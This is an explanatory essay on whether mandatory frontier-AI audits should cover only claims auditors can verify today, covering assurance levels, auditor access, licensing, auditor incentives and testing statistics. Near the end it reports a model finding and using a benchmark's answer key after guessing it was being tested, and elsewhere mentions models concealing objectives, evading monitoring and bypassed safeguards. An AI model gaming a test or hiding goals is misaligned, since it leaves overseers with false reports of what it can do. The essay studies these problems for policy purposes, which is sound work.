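# Should mandatory AI audits be limited to what auditors can verify today?

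## What an AI audit checks, and what limiting its scope means

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. The auditor might test whether a chatbot can help with hacking, read the minutes of the meeting where executives approved its release, or compare the company's published safety policy with what its engineers do. Company accounts and consumer goods have been audited for much longer, and there too outsiders rely on a specialist who has seen confidential material and reports a conclusion. The current debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose developers keep most technical details private.

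Legislators have begun to make such audits compulsory. Should they require conclusions only on claims that auditors can verify today, or also on claims that nobody can yet check? In July 2026 Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, becoming the first US state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), contrasts the act with laws built mainly on disclosure, including parts of the European Union's AI Act. In September California adopted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Technology leaders signed a voluntary White House accord the same month, as CBS News reported in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy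 Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", while the software industry group BSA called California's framework for approving auditors premature. The most demanding kinds of audit are not yet feasible, although Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect some systems to merit them eventually.

### Audits, evaluations and licences

An evaluation is a test of a model. A tester might set it a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it solves. (Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of organisations.) The score alone doesn't show whether solving forty of the hundred is acceptable, whether the company tested the version it sells, or whether a bad score would have stopped the release. An auditor examines such questions. In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, a qualified party systematically examines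 an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Evaluations usually supply part of the evidence.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a survey of American proposals, defines a licence as permission to do something that the law otherwise prohibits. In one of its examples, a vaccine manufacturer submits its preclinical and clinical studies to the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews them and sometimes conducts an inspection. The manufacturer may not sell the vaccine before the agency approves it. An audit does not by itself grant or withhold permission, but a legislature can combine audits with licensing. Under a framework from US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, companies would need a licence to deploy sophisticated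 general-purpose models, and an oversight body would audit them.

A mandate can be a legal duty to hold a licence or only a legal duty to undergo an audit. Missing evidence can keep a product off the market if a licence is required, but it may only be noted in a report if the law requires just an audit.

### Who audits, and against what

Guha and colleagues sort audits by who performs them. A company's own employees perform first-party audits, as when bank teams separate from the business units validate financial models. A customer performs or commissions a second-party audit, as when a government agency examines an AI tool it is thinking of buying. Third-party auditors are supposed to be independent of the company. Financial accounting usually considers auditors independent if they receive nothing from the company except audit fees. A stricter standard would rule out even the fees, as with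 public inspections. The mandates in dispute concern third-party audits because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers have a conflict of interest, although outsiders without one often lack the information that developers have.

An audit judges its subject against criteria, and American financial accounting has two sets. Reporting standards tell a company how to present its figures, such as when to recognise revenue, and auditing standards tell the auditor how to check those figures. Both took a long time to develop. Financial audits go back to the mid-nineteenth century, but the United States standardised its accounting only in the twentieth, when regulators responded to the crash of 1929 by requiring public companies to have audits. For frontier AI, even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are nascent, according to Brundage and colleagues.

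New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of AI used in hiring before it had settled the audit criteria. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice as comments and requests for clarification came in. The final rule of April 2023 named specific metrics, chiefly an "impact ratio", which compares how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. Guha and colleagues argue that auditors will interpret a broad criterion such as "does not discriminate" in very different ways, while a single metric can miss systems that are biased in some other way. Precise criteria also make a claim auditable partly by replacing it with a narrower one, so a legislature can limit an audit's scope through its choice of criteria without announcing a limit.

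### How sure the auditor has to be

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit conclusion gives to those who rely on it. Accountants distinguish two levels, limited and reasonable. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a note from Kenya's accountancy institute on the international standard for checking sustainability reports, describes both. For limited assurance, the auditor performs fewer procedures and concludes, in negative form, that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the information is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, which is still short of certainty, takes more extensive work and ends in a positive statement that the information meets the criteria.

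The negative form of conclusion used in limited assurance needs careful reading, because an auditor can write the same sentence after three tests or three thousand. Even so, most jurisdictions that are making sustainability assurance compulsory start with limited assurance and plan to move to reasonable assurance over time, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), guidance from the international standard-setter for auditors. According to the same guidance, some investors may want more from the outset because they are used to audited financial statements.

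Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier AI. The lowest corresponds to limited assurance and the second to reasonable assurance. The top level borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, where inspectors must assume that the other side will cheat if it can.

| Level | Length of engagement | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
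|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
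| 3, high | Several years | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

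The 2027 dates assume significant investment soon. An audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, around $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year above that, though the paper calls the uncertainty in these estimates very high.

The example conclusions differ in subject as well as in strength. At the first level of assurance, the auditor can draw conclusions about one system but says little about the company as a whole. The auditor can draw conclusions about everything the company is training only at the third level. A legislature that sets the level of assurance therefore partly determines which claims an audit can settle.

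### What the auditor may see

Access is whatever the developer lets the auditor examine. The usual classification for AI audits comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing and added "outside-the-box" for access to everything around the model.

With black-box access, an auditor sends the system requests and reads its outputs. The auditor can see whether the system refuses to write malicious software, but not whether the refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. A refusal that came from the filter is much less reassuring if someone steals the model without it.

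Grey-box access gives an auditor a partial view of a model's internals. For example, an auditor might see the probabilities that a language model assigned to possible next words. The auditor can use these to tell when the model only narrowly refused a request, and to search for a wording that would make it comply.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights (the numbers set during training), activations (the values it computes while handling a request) and gradients (which indicate how small changes would alter the result). The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, to look for dangerous abilities that it has but does not normally show. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. A developer worried about theft can offer what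 the paper calls de facto white-box access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like but prevents them from copying the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. An auditor with the training data can find out whether a model scored well on an exam because the questions were in its training material. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, records of computing use, interviews and casual conversations with employees. Interviews let an auditor learn how the company makes release decisions in practice, which may differ from the written policy.

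These categories do not form a single scale. Even with all of a model's weights, an auditor needs documents to assess how the company collected its data, and attacking the model requires access to the model itself. The boundaries between the labels also vary. Casper and colleagues count output probabilities as grey-box information, whereas the first assurance level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme includes nearly the same thing as black-box access. A statute would do better to list what the auditor receives than to rely on these labels.

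Verification capacity is what auditors can establish with the methods, access, staff and standards they now have. Of these, access is the one a legislature can change most directly. Outside evaluators still typically get only black-box access, so some claims that look unverifiable today may be verifiable if auditors are given more access.

### Three things a law can limit

Suppose a developer states that its model cannot reliably help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack, but auditors cannot confirm this to the standard of a financial audit. A legislature could account for this shortfall in several places in the law.

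The legislature can narrow the audit's scope, meaning the claims, systems and practices on which the auditor must reach a conclusion. The statute could leave out the cyberattack claim and perhaps require the auditor to check only whether the company carried out the tests it had promised. Alternatively, the law could keep the claim but require less assurance, so that the auditor may report that several weeks of testing turned up nothing to contradict it. Or the legislature could keep both the claim and the high standard, and decide what follows when the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, which accountants formally report as a disclaimer of opinion. The law might let the company release the model anyway, make it publish the disclaimer, or forbid release until somebody produces the evidence.

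Strictly speaking, a cap is the first of these choices, a rule that limits an audit's scope to what auditors can verify today. Lower assurance and milder consequences are separate policies, though any of the three may satisfy people who object to "unverifiable mandates". How severe a mandate is depends on all three choices together. If the law requires high assurance for a claim that nobody can verify and forbids release without it, the audit requirement is in effect a ban on release.

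An audit requirement can be broad in scope and still carry light consequences, as the EU's Digital Services Act shows. Auditors must assess at least once a year whether very large platforms and search engines comply with all their obligations under the act, according to the Commission announcement carried by IEU Monitoring (2023). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which sets out the detailed rules, also requires a reasonable level of assurance. But a platform does not need a favourable opinion to stay open. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal, the company must publish the report within three months, and regulators can take the results into account in their supervision. Vaccine licensing, by contrast, involves a review of a single product, which the manufacturer cannot sell without approval.

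## The case for and against limiting audits to what can be verified

Most of the public argument has been about broader questions, namely whether governments should license AI developers and how much evidence should come before regulation. Lawyers and computer scientists on both sides have made arguments that also apply to limiting audits to what auditors can verify today, though some apply much better than others.

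### Impossible duties

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* that a rule nobody can obey is defective as law. He imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is to demand what his subjects cannot do. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a set of course notes, quotes Fuller's view that nobody can have a moral obligation to obey a rule that "commanded the impossible". Applied to audits, this argument implies that legislatures should not require auditors to establish that a frontier model has no hidden objective, because no auditor can now do so.

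The course notes reject part of Fuller's theory, because a state can have real laws that nobody is morally obliged to obey, but they accept that the rule of law depends on his conditions. An opponent of a cap can accept this too and still argue that the duty has been misdescribed. Certifying that a model is harmless may be impossible, but an auditor can always comply with a duty to investigate and then report either a conclusion or a disclaimer of opinion. Even a developer that is forbidden to release a model without proof can obey the law by not releasing it. The financial cost might ruin a company that sells nothing else, which is a reason to object to the rule, but the company could still comply.

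Fuller's principle therefore rules out few mandates. It would count against a statute that fined auditors for every disclaimer, because an auditor who could not verify a claim and honestly said so would have no way to comply.

### Duties without agreed methods

Guha and colleagues raise a more practical objection. They call a rule technically feasible if agreed technical solutions exist for carrying it out. A rule may fail this test because the technology doesn't exist, because experts define the goal in incompatible ways, as they do with fairness, or because the available methods force a trade-off. For example, a company that collects less personal data to protect privacy has less data with which to test for bias. A rule that every AI system must explain its predictions runs into all three problems. Guha and colleagues warn that legislatures that ignore feasibility will get "window dressing"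 at best and perverse results at worst.

The argument for the limit is that an audit's conclusion is useful only if another competent auditor would have reached it too. Auditors without agreed methods will reach different conclusions on the same facts, so the public will get only the appearance of a check. Even inspectors with a written code can be inconsistent. In one study that Guha and colleagues cite, health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation.

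But a randomised trial found that training and peer review made health inspectors more accurate and more consistent, and the city didn't have to stop inspecting kitchens in the meantime. Guha and colleagues themselves recommend third-party audits of AI, overseen by a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief making the same argument, recommends such audits as a way for the government to verify industry claims without drastically increasing its own capacity. The lack of agreed methods is a good reason to make auditors disclose how they reached a conclusion and to stop them from certifying a vague quality such as "trustworthiness", but a weaker reason to drop a claim from the audit altogether.

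### Licences and incumbents

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticised licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023. They argued that a licence keeps dangerous models out of the wrong hands only if the government can stop people from training them without one. Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more people can do it, and governments would need increasingly draconian surveillance of data centres to find those without a licence. Companies that obey the law would have to pay for compliance, which the largest can best afford, so licensing would protect the biggest companies from competition without stopping reckless developers.

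According to the essay, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. These figures are dated, but the argument depends on the trend. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible but would gain a few years at most.

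Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, reached a similar view from experience. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls overseeing more than three million radio spectrum licences. Broadcasters originally accepted expectations of diversity and fairness along with their licences, but the industry got those expectations weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the holders' business. Others broadcast without a licence, including a pirate station that the commission shut down, which ran from a Brooklyn attic on a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" built on open models. The wider record of licensing is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite a 2015 White House report that found occupational licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupations, but they also cite studies in which service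 quality rose after states began to license health workers.

Limiting audits to what can be verified would solve none of these problems. A company without a licence is shut out whether the licence requires a broad audit or a narrow one, and a pirate developer would ignore either requirement. Wheeler would drop the licence but keep the proposal's behavioural standards and specialised regulator. Some of the worry also applies to audits, because broad ones cost more and the expense is hardest on small companies. Guha and colleagues add that if the government must review an audit before a model is released, the audit can function as a licence. A legislature could respond by exempting small developers or by letting models go on sale despite an unfavourable report. A legislator who expects safety methods to improve soon might also think it worthwhile to gain a few years.

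### False comfort

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, November 2022) that a poor audit can do harm. People take fewer precautions with a product that has passed an audit, and a weak audit passes many products that it should fail, so people may be worse off with a weak audit than with none. Goodman and Tréhu call the result "audit-washing", by analogy with companies that gain a green reputation through cosmetic steps. One of their examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times in the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping laws.

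To see how useful a weak audit can be, suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe. The audit catches 60% of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones.

| | Fails the audit | Passes the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe models | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 models that pass, 40 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 4.5%. An insurer can use that lower figure to set a better premium. But a hospital that takes a pass as proof of safety will ignore the remaining risk.

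The harm from the hospital's mistake can outweigh the benefit of the audit. If failed models stay off the market, 40 unsafe models are in use instead of 100. But total harm still goes up if users drop their precautions after a pass and each remaining unsafe model does more than two and a half times as much harm as before. The result is worse if the law lets failed models stay on sale, unless customers avoid them.

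The catch rate may also be unknown. Measuring it requires running the audit on models already known to be unsafe, and there may be few known models with a hidden objective or a weakness to a new kind of attack. If the true catch rate were 20%, the risk after a pass would be about 8.6%, but the certificate would look the same.

With a cap, the auditor would say nothing about the doubtful claim, and a careful reader would go on assuming a risk of 10%. This prevents false comfort only if readers notice what the audit left out, and they may not. According to Guha and colleagues, HireVue, which sells hiring software, publicised that its product had passed a civil rights audit but appears to have severely limited the audit's scope. People had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the audit. The narrow scope in this case helped create false comfort. Google's assessment had a similar weakness,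 since such assessments compare a company with its own goals and not with an outside standard.

Goodman and Tréhu therefore want clearer rules about who audits what, and how, rather than fewer audits. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) also warn that current approaches to audit standards can be actively harmful and that internal audits easily become "safety-washing". But they call for credible standards and consider external audits better. One modest remedy would be to report an audit's error rates beside its result, or to state that nobody has measured them.

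Facebook's civil rights audit, which Goodman and Tréhu discuss, went wrong in another way. The auditors' 89-page report, published in July 2020, openly criticized the company, calling some of its decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Better verification would not have helped, because the company said it would not make every change the auditors wanted, and no rule obliged it to.

### Telling good auditors from bad

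Suppose careful auditing costs more than careless auditing, and neither the government nor the public can tell the difference. Careless auditors will make more money, and careful ones will leave the business or lower their standards. Requiring auditors to check what nobody can yet check well would then mainly create work for careless auditors.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. In the main example, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of profit per client, while a low-quality auditor breaks even and catches none. Each company chooses to develop its systems safely always, never, or only when it sees that its auditor is high-quality. The government can't tell which auditors are high-quality, and if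 it pays them all the same fee, low-quality work remains more profitable by 1 unit.

In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not work. Companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so that auditor catches nobody, collects no bounty and still loses 1 unit. Auditors then stop investing in quality, and companies go back to being unsafe.

It works better for the government to pay every auditor in advance and take the money back if the auditor turns out to have passed an unsafe company. Suppose the payment is 1.2 units and good work costs an extra 1 unit. A good auditor whose client behaves safely keeps the payment and ends up with 0.2. A bad auditor's client behaves unsafely, so the government reclaims the payment and the auditor ends up with 0. Good work is more profitable whenever the payment exceeds its extra cost. Even so, not every auditor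 in the simulation chooses to do good work, and larger payments cause more overregulation where the risks are low.

This is a model with no data from a real audit market, but field evidence also suggests that the source of auditors' fees matters. Guha and colleagues cite randomised trials in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when their fees came from government funding rather than from the companies they audited.

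Bova's solution depends on the government finding out later that an auditor missed something. If an auditor wrongly certified that a chatbot cannot help novices break into computer networks, a series of break-ins would eventually expose the mistake. But a model certified as having no hidden objective could have one for years without anyone noticing, and the government would never reclaim the fee. The market argument therefore supports limiting claims that could be false without anyone finding out. It gives much less support to limiting claims that are hard to check in advance but that later events will test.

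### A reward for staying hard to audit

One argument against a cap is that developers could reduce their obligations by making themselves harder to audit. A cap would make those obligations depend on what auditors can verify, and developers control much of that because they decide which records to keep and how much access to give.

Under a simple cap that limits audits to what auditors can verify, a company with worse records can have an easier audit. For example, a company might promise to run certain safety tests on the final version of a model. If it keeps a log of its tests and model versions, an auditor can check the promise and might find that the company broke it. Without a log, the auditor can't verify the promise and so doesn't have to reach a conclusion on it.

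Companies already have reasons to avoid putting risks in writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as an example of how internal messages about risks can contribute to losing a case. According to Guha and colleagues, companies restrict outside auditors by insisting on reviewing the audit before publication, claiming trade secrets, or writing prohibitive terms of service. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, framed the questions its own auditors asked.

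All of this happened without a cap. A cap would very plausibly make it worse, but that is an inference, and nobody has measured how large the effect would be.

Supporters of a cap can reply by defining "verifiable" more carefully. The law could require full access and adequate records, and exclude only what an auditor could not establish even with both. A company without a log would then fail its audit instead of escaping part of it. This would remove most of the incentive to be hard to audit, but not all of it, since developers also choose how to design their models and whether to fund research into inspecting them. Regulators would also have to judge what an auditor with full access and adequate records could establish, and the developer would probably know more about that than anyone else.

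Casper and colleagues would change the incentive directly. They want developers to document their risks and safety measures under outside scrutiny, and they want courts to compare a defendant's documentation with that of its peers, so that poor records would count against a company.

### What is easy to measure

Companies and auditors will concentrate on the claims that an audit must settle. If lawmakers choose those claims because they are measurable, serious risks that are hard to measure will get less attention than they deserve.

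Casper and colleagues give an example from research on bias. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, and testers can easily spot such statements. After this training, models still show subtler bias in the words and ideas they associate with different groups. An audit that checked only for hostile statements would pass them. Rare disasters are another difficulty. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of this record.

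Auditors may drift towards what they can measure even if audits aren't limited to it. An auditor who has to reach a conclusion on a claim with no good test may pick the nearest available test and report the score. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic 2024 study that found that many benchmarks meant to show whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected the systems' general capabilities. New York City similarly reduced the broad idea of bias in hiring to a few ratios. A wide scope protects against this only if the auditor is allowed to say that no adequate test exists.

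A legislature could also address hard-to-measure risks without audits. Guha and colleagues recommend mandatory or voluntary reporting of adverse events, which takes limited technical capacity and can reveal risks nobody predicted. Incident reports suit frequent, limited harms, but they come too late for a harm that might be catastrophic the first time it occurs. The objection to limiting audits to what can be verified is strongest for harms of that kind.

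### Whether duties produce methods

Good audit methods are expensive to develop, and auditors will not develop them unless someone pays. A legal requirement to audit a claim creates paying customers, so leaving the claim out of the mandate slows the research that would make it verifiable.

American accounting fits this argument, since regulators mandated audits before there were uniform rules. The first official standard-setting body dates from 1938–39. Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing in their case for government-mandated AI audits by professionals who follow established standards. Financial audits were slow to improve, though, and further intervention was needed. The profession's self-regulation did not prevent the Enron scandal, after which Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Researchers have found that the board's inspections improved audit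 quality, yet the board still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022.

Fingerprinting fits less well. After the attacks of September 2001, American policymakers urgently wanted biometric checks at airports. They could draw on research into automated fingerprint matching that dated back to 1967 and on technical standards from 1986 and 1993. Even so, the government did not collect ten fingerprints at all visa-issuing posts and American airports until 2008. The demand sped up the use of a technology that scientists had already spent decades developing.

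A mandate can probably help most where auditors lack staff, access or common standards, since money and legal authority can supply all three. It is less certain to produce a scientific discovery. Accountants could agree on when a company should count a sale as revenue, but no committee can settle by agreement whether a model has a hidden objective. A mandate would also fund poor methods, as in the market that Bova models, unless someone checked the auditors' work.

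### Waiting for evidence

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues think that setting such a standard too high is self-defeating. AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks and have little reason to publish it unless the law makes them, so a government that waits for the evidence before it imposes audits may never get it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began to threaten users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but published no report on its causes, so other developers could not learn from them.

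The paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information, usually at a much lower cost. The paper proposes 15 process rules, including independent risk assessments with a report on the assessors' access, methods and findings. In February 2025, it found that none of the seven jurisdictions it surveyed fully required these assessments, though China, the EU and South Korea partly did.

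A requirement to undergo an audit and publish the result is process regulation. It becomes a substantive rule if the developer needs a favourable result to release a model, and by the paper's reasoning, thin evidence could then be a reason to wait before imposing it. The argument therefore supports audits with a broad scope and light consequences, but not blocking a release whenever the auditor is unsure.

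An inconclusive audit can also be useful. If the auditor reported which tests they tried, why those tests failed and what the company refused to show, legislators would learn where to spend money and whether to demand more access. Casper and colleagues expect the burden on leading developers to be small, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to risk assessments. The burden could be larger for smaller competitors that have made no such commitment.

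Both sides also appeal to history. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. Guha and colleagues recall the alarm about synthetic biology in 2010, when some people feared that amateurs would soon make biological weapons at home. Those fears did not come true. The tobacco case is a good reason to be suspicious of an industry's motives, but it isn't evidence about whether an auditor can check a particular claim about a particular model.

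### Facts and the risk of error

Researchers could investigate several of these disagreements by comparing the records developers keep under different audit laws, asking insurers and customers what they think a passed audit means, and counting how many deliberately planted faults auditors catch in test models. Evidence from other industries already bears on how to pay and train auditors. Someone who supports limiting audits because they mislead the public should reconsider if readers turn out to understand published error rates. Opponents who argue that a limit gives developers a reason to stay unauditable should reconsider if strict rules on access and record-keeping remove that incentive.

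Two people could agree on all these facts and still want different laws. In the invented example above, the audit passes 40 unsafe models and fails 45 safe ones. Suppose a stricter version catches 80% of unsafe models but fails 20% of safe ones. It would pass 20 unsafe models and fail 180 safe ones. Compared with the original audit, it would stop 20 more unsafe models and hold back 135 more safe ones, or nearly seven for each additional unsafe model stopped. Whether the stricter audit is better depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to withhold a safe one, which can't be determined by measuring the audit's accuracy.

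The two kinds of error also harm different people. If an unsafe model passes, the harm falls on its users and on bystanders who never agreed to the risk, whereas if a safe model fails, its developer loses money and would-be users lose its benefits. Casper and colleagues consider some unnecessary paperwork for companies practically negligible compared with the dangers of AI, while Guha and colleagues worry that heavy requirements will leave the benefits of AI to a few large corporations. They disagree partly about what will happen and partly about whose losses are more important to prevent.

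When an auditor cannot reach a conclusion about a claim, the law still has to decide who bears the risk. Under vaccine licensing, the manufacturer does. If an AI audit leaves out the claims that auditors cannot verify and the model can still go on sale, the risk falls on the people the model might harm.

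## Sorting the claims an audit is asked to settle

An auditor cannot test the claim "this model is safe" because it doesn't specify who is supposed to be safe, in what use, or how often the model may fail. Before requiring an audit, a lawmaker has to break the claim into narrower ones and ask what evidence could settle each. Most claims about frontier models are of five kinds. The examples below concern an invented company that sells a general-purpose chatbot.

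| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed a procedure | It ran all its promised safety tests on the version it released | Test logs, version records, interviews with staff |
| A measured rate lies within a bound | The chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations | Many trials on realistic conversations, with an agreed definition of "dangerous" |
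| A dangerous ability is present | The model can break into a well-defended computer network | One success that the auditor can reproduce |
| A dangerous ability is absent | The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | Failed attempts by skilled testers, which count for something but do not settle the claim |
| A hidden objective is absent | The model is not pursuing a goal that it conceals from its developer | No agreed evidence yet |

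A claim's wording can make it unclear what kind of claim it is. "Our model refuses to help with biological weapons" may mean that the model refused 99.9% of the requests on a particular list, which is a claim about a rate. Most readers will take it to mean that nobody can get such help from the model, which is a claim that an ability is absent. The company may have good evidence for the first claim but almost none for the second.

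Procedure claims are the easiest to settle because they depend on records, not on any science of AI. But a company can faithfully follow a poor procedure and still release a dangerous model.

### Presence and absence

Tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but can never establish a maximum. Their main example is a hacking test called CyberSecEval 2, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better software tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. Nobody had retrained the model between the tests,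 so an auditor who had certified it as a poor hacker after the first one would have been wrong.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. It mentions a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already on the market.

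Looking for an ability also takes a different test from measuring a rate. An auditor measuring a rate needs many trials under ordinary conditions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends testing what a model can do at its best with a few long attempts, in which people clear incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Testers can't do this for hundreds of tasks, so a large automated test suite may be the wrong way to test an absence claim.

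*Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of academic AI testing, concludes that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it states how the testers tried to bring those abilities out. A limited-assurance conclusion that weeks of testing found nothing is therefore more useful if it also describes the testers' skills and tools, so that readers can compare them with a likely attacker's.

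To assess misuse, an auditor only needs to know how testers compare with attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess misuse if they were better at this than any attacker. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They may well outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a foreign intelligence service, and they lose most of their advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. The comparison doesn't help auditors assess the risk that the model will act on its own, because it might then use abilities that no human tester has managed to draw out.

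An auditor can measure how often a search finds an ability by running it on a model already known to have it, which Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calls a "positive control". The rate of false alarms matters just as much. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with invented figures, in which a search raises the alarm on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the search instead raises the alarm on 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A reader needs both rates to interpret a search that finds nothing, so a developer that reports only how often its testers succeed has not given enough information.

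Even a claim that a model has an ability needs care. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues point out in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) that the score then partly measured the model's skill at exploiting the test. An auditor therefore has to look at how the model succeeded as well as whether it did.

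### The rule of three

An auditor who runs 1,000 trials without seeing a failure could easily have missed a rare one, so the model's failure rate may still be above zero. A simple statistical calculation gives the highest plausible rate.

Let p be the probability that the model fails in any one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The probability that n trials are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. So the auditor solves

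(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n.

For 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. This would be reassuring for a product that people use a few times a year, but a chatbot used 10 million times a day could fail 30,000 times a day and still be within the bound. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million clean trials.

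| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day within the bound, at 10 million uses | Chance that a model that fails once in 10,000 uses passes every trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | Less than 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 | Practically zero |

The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, because a model with 1,000 clean trials may have a true failure rate of zero even though the auditor hasn't tested enough to say so. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, drug regulators use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, but the rule can make some side effects look more frequent than they are.

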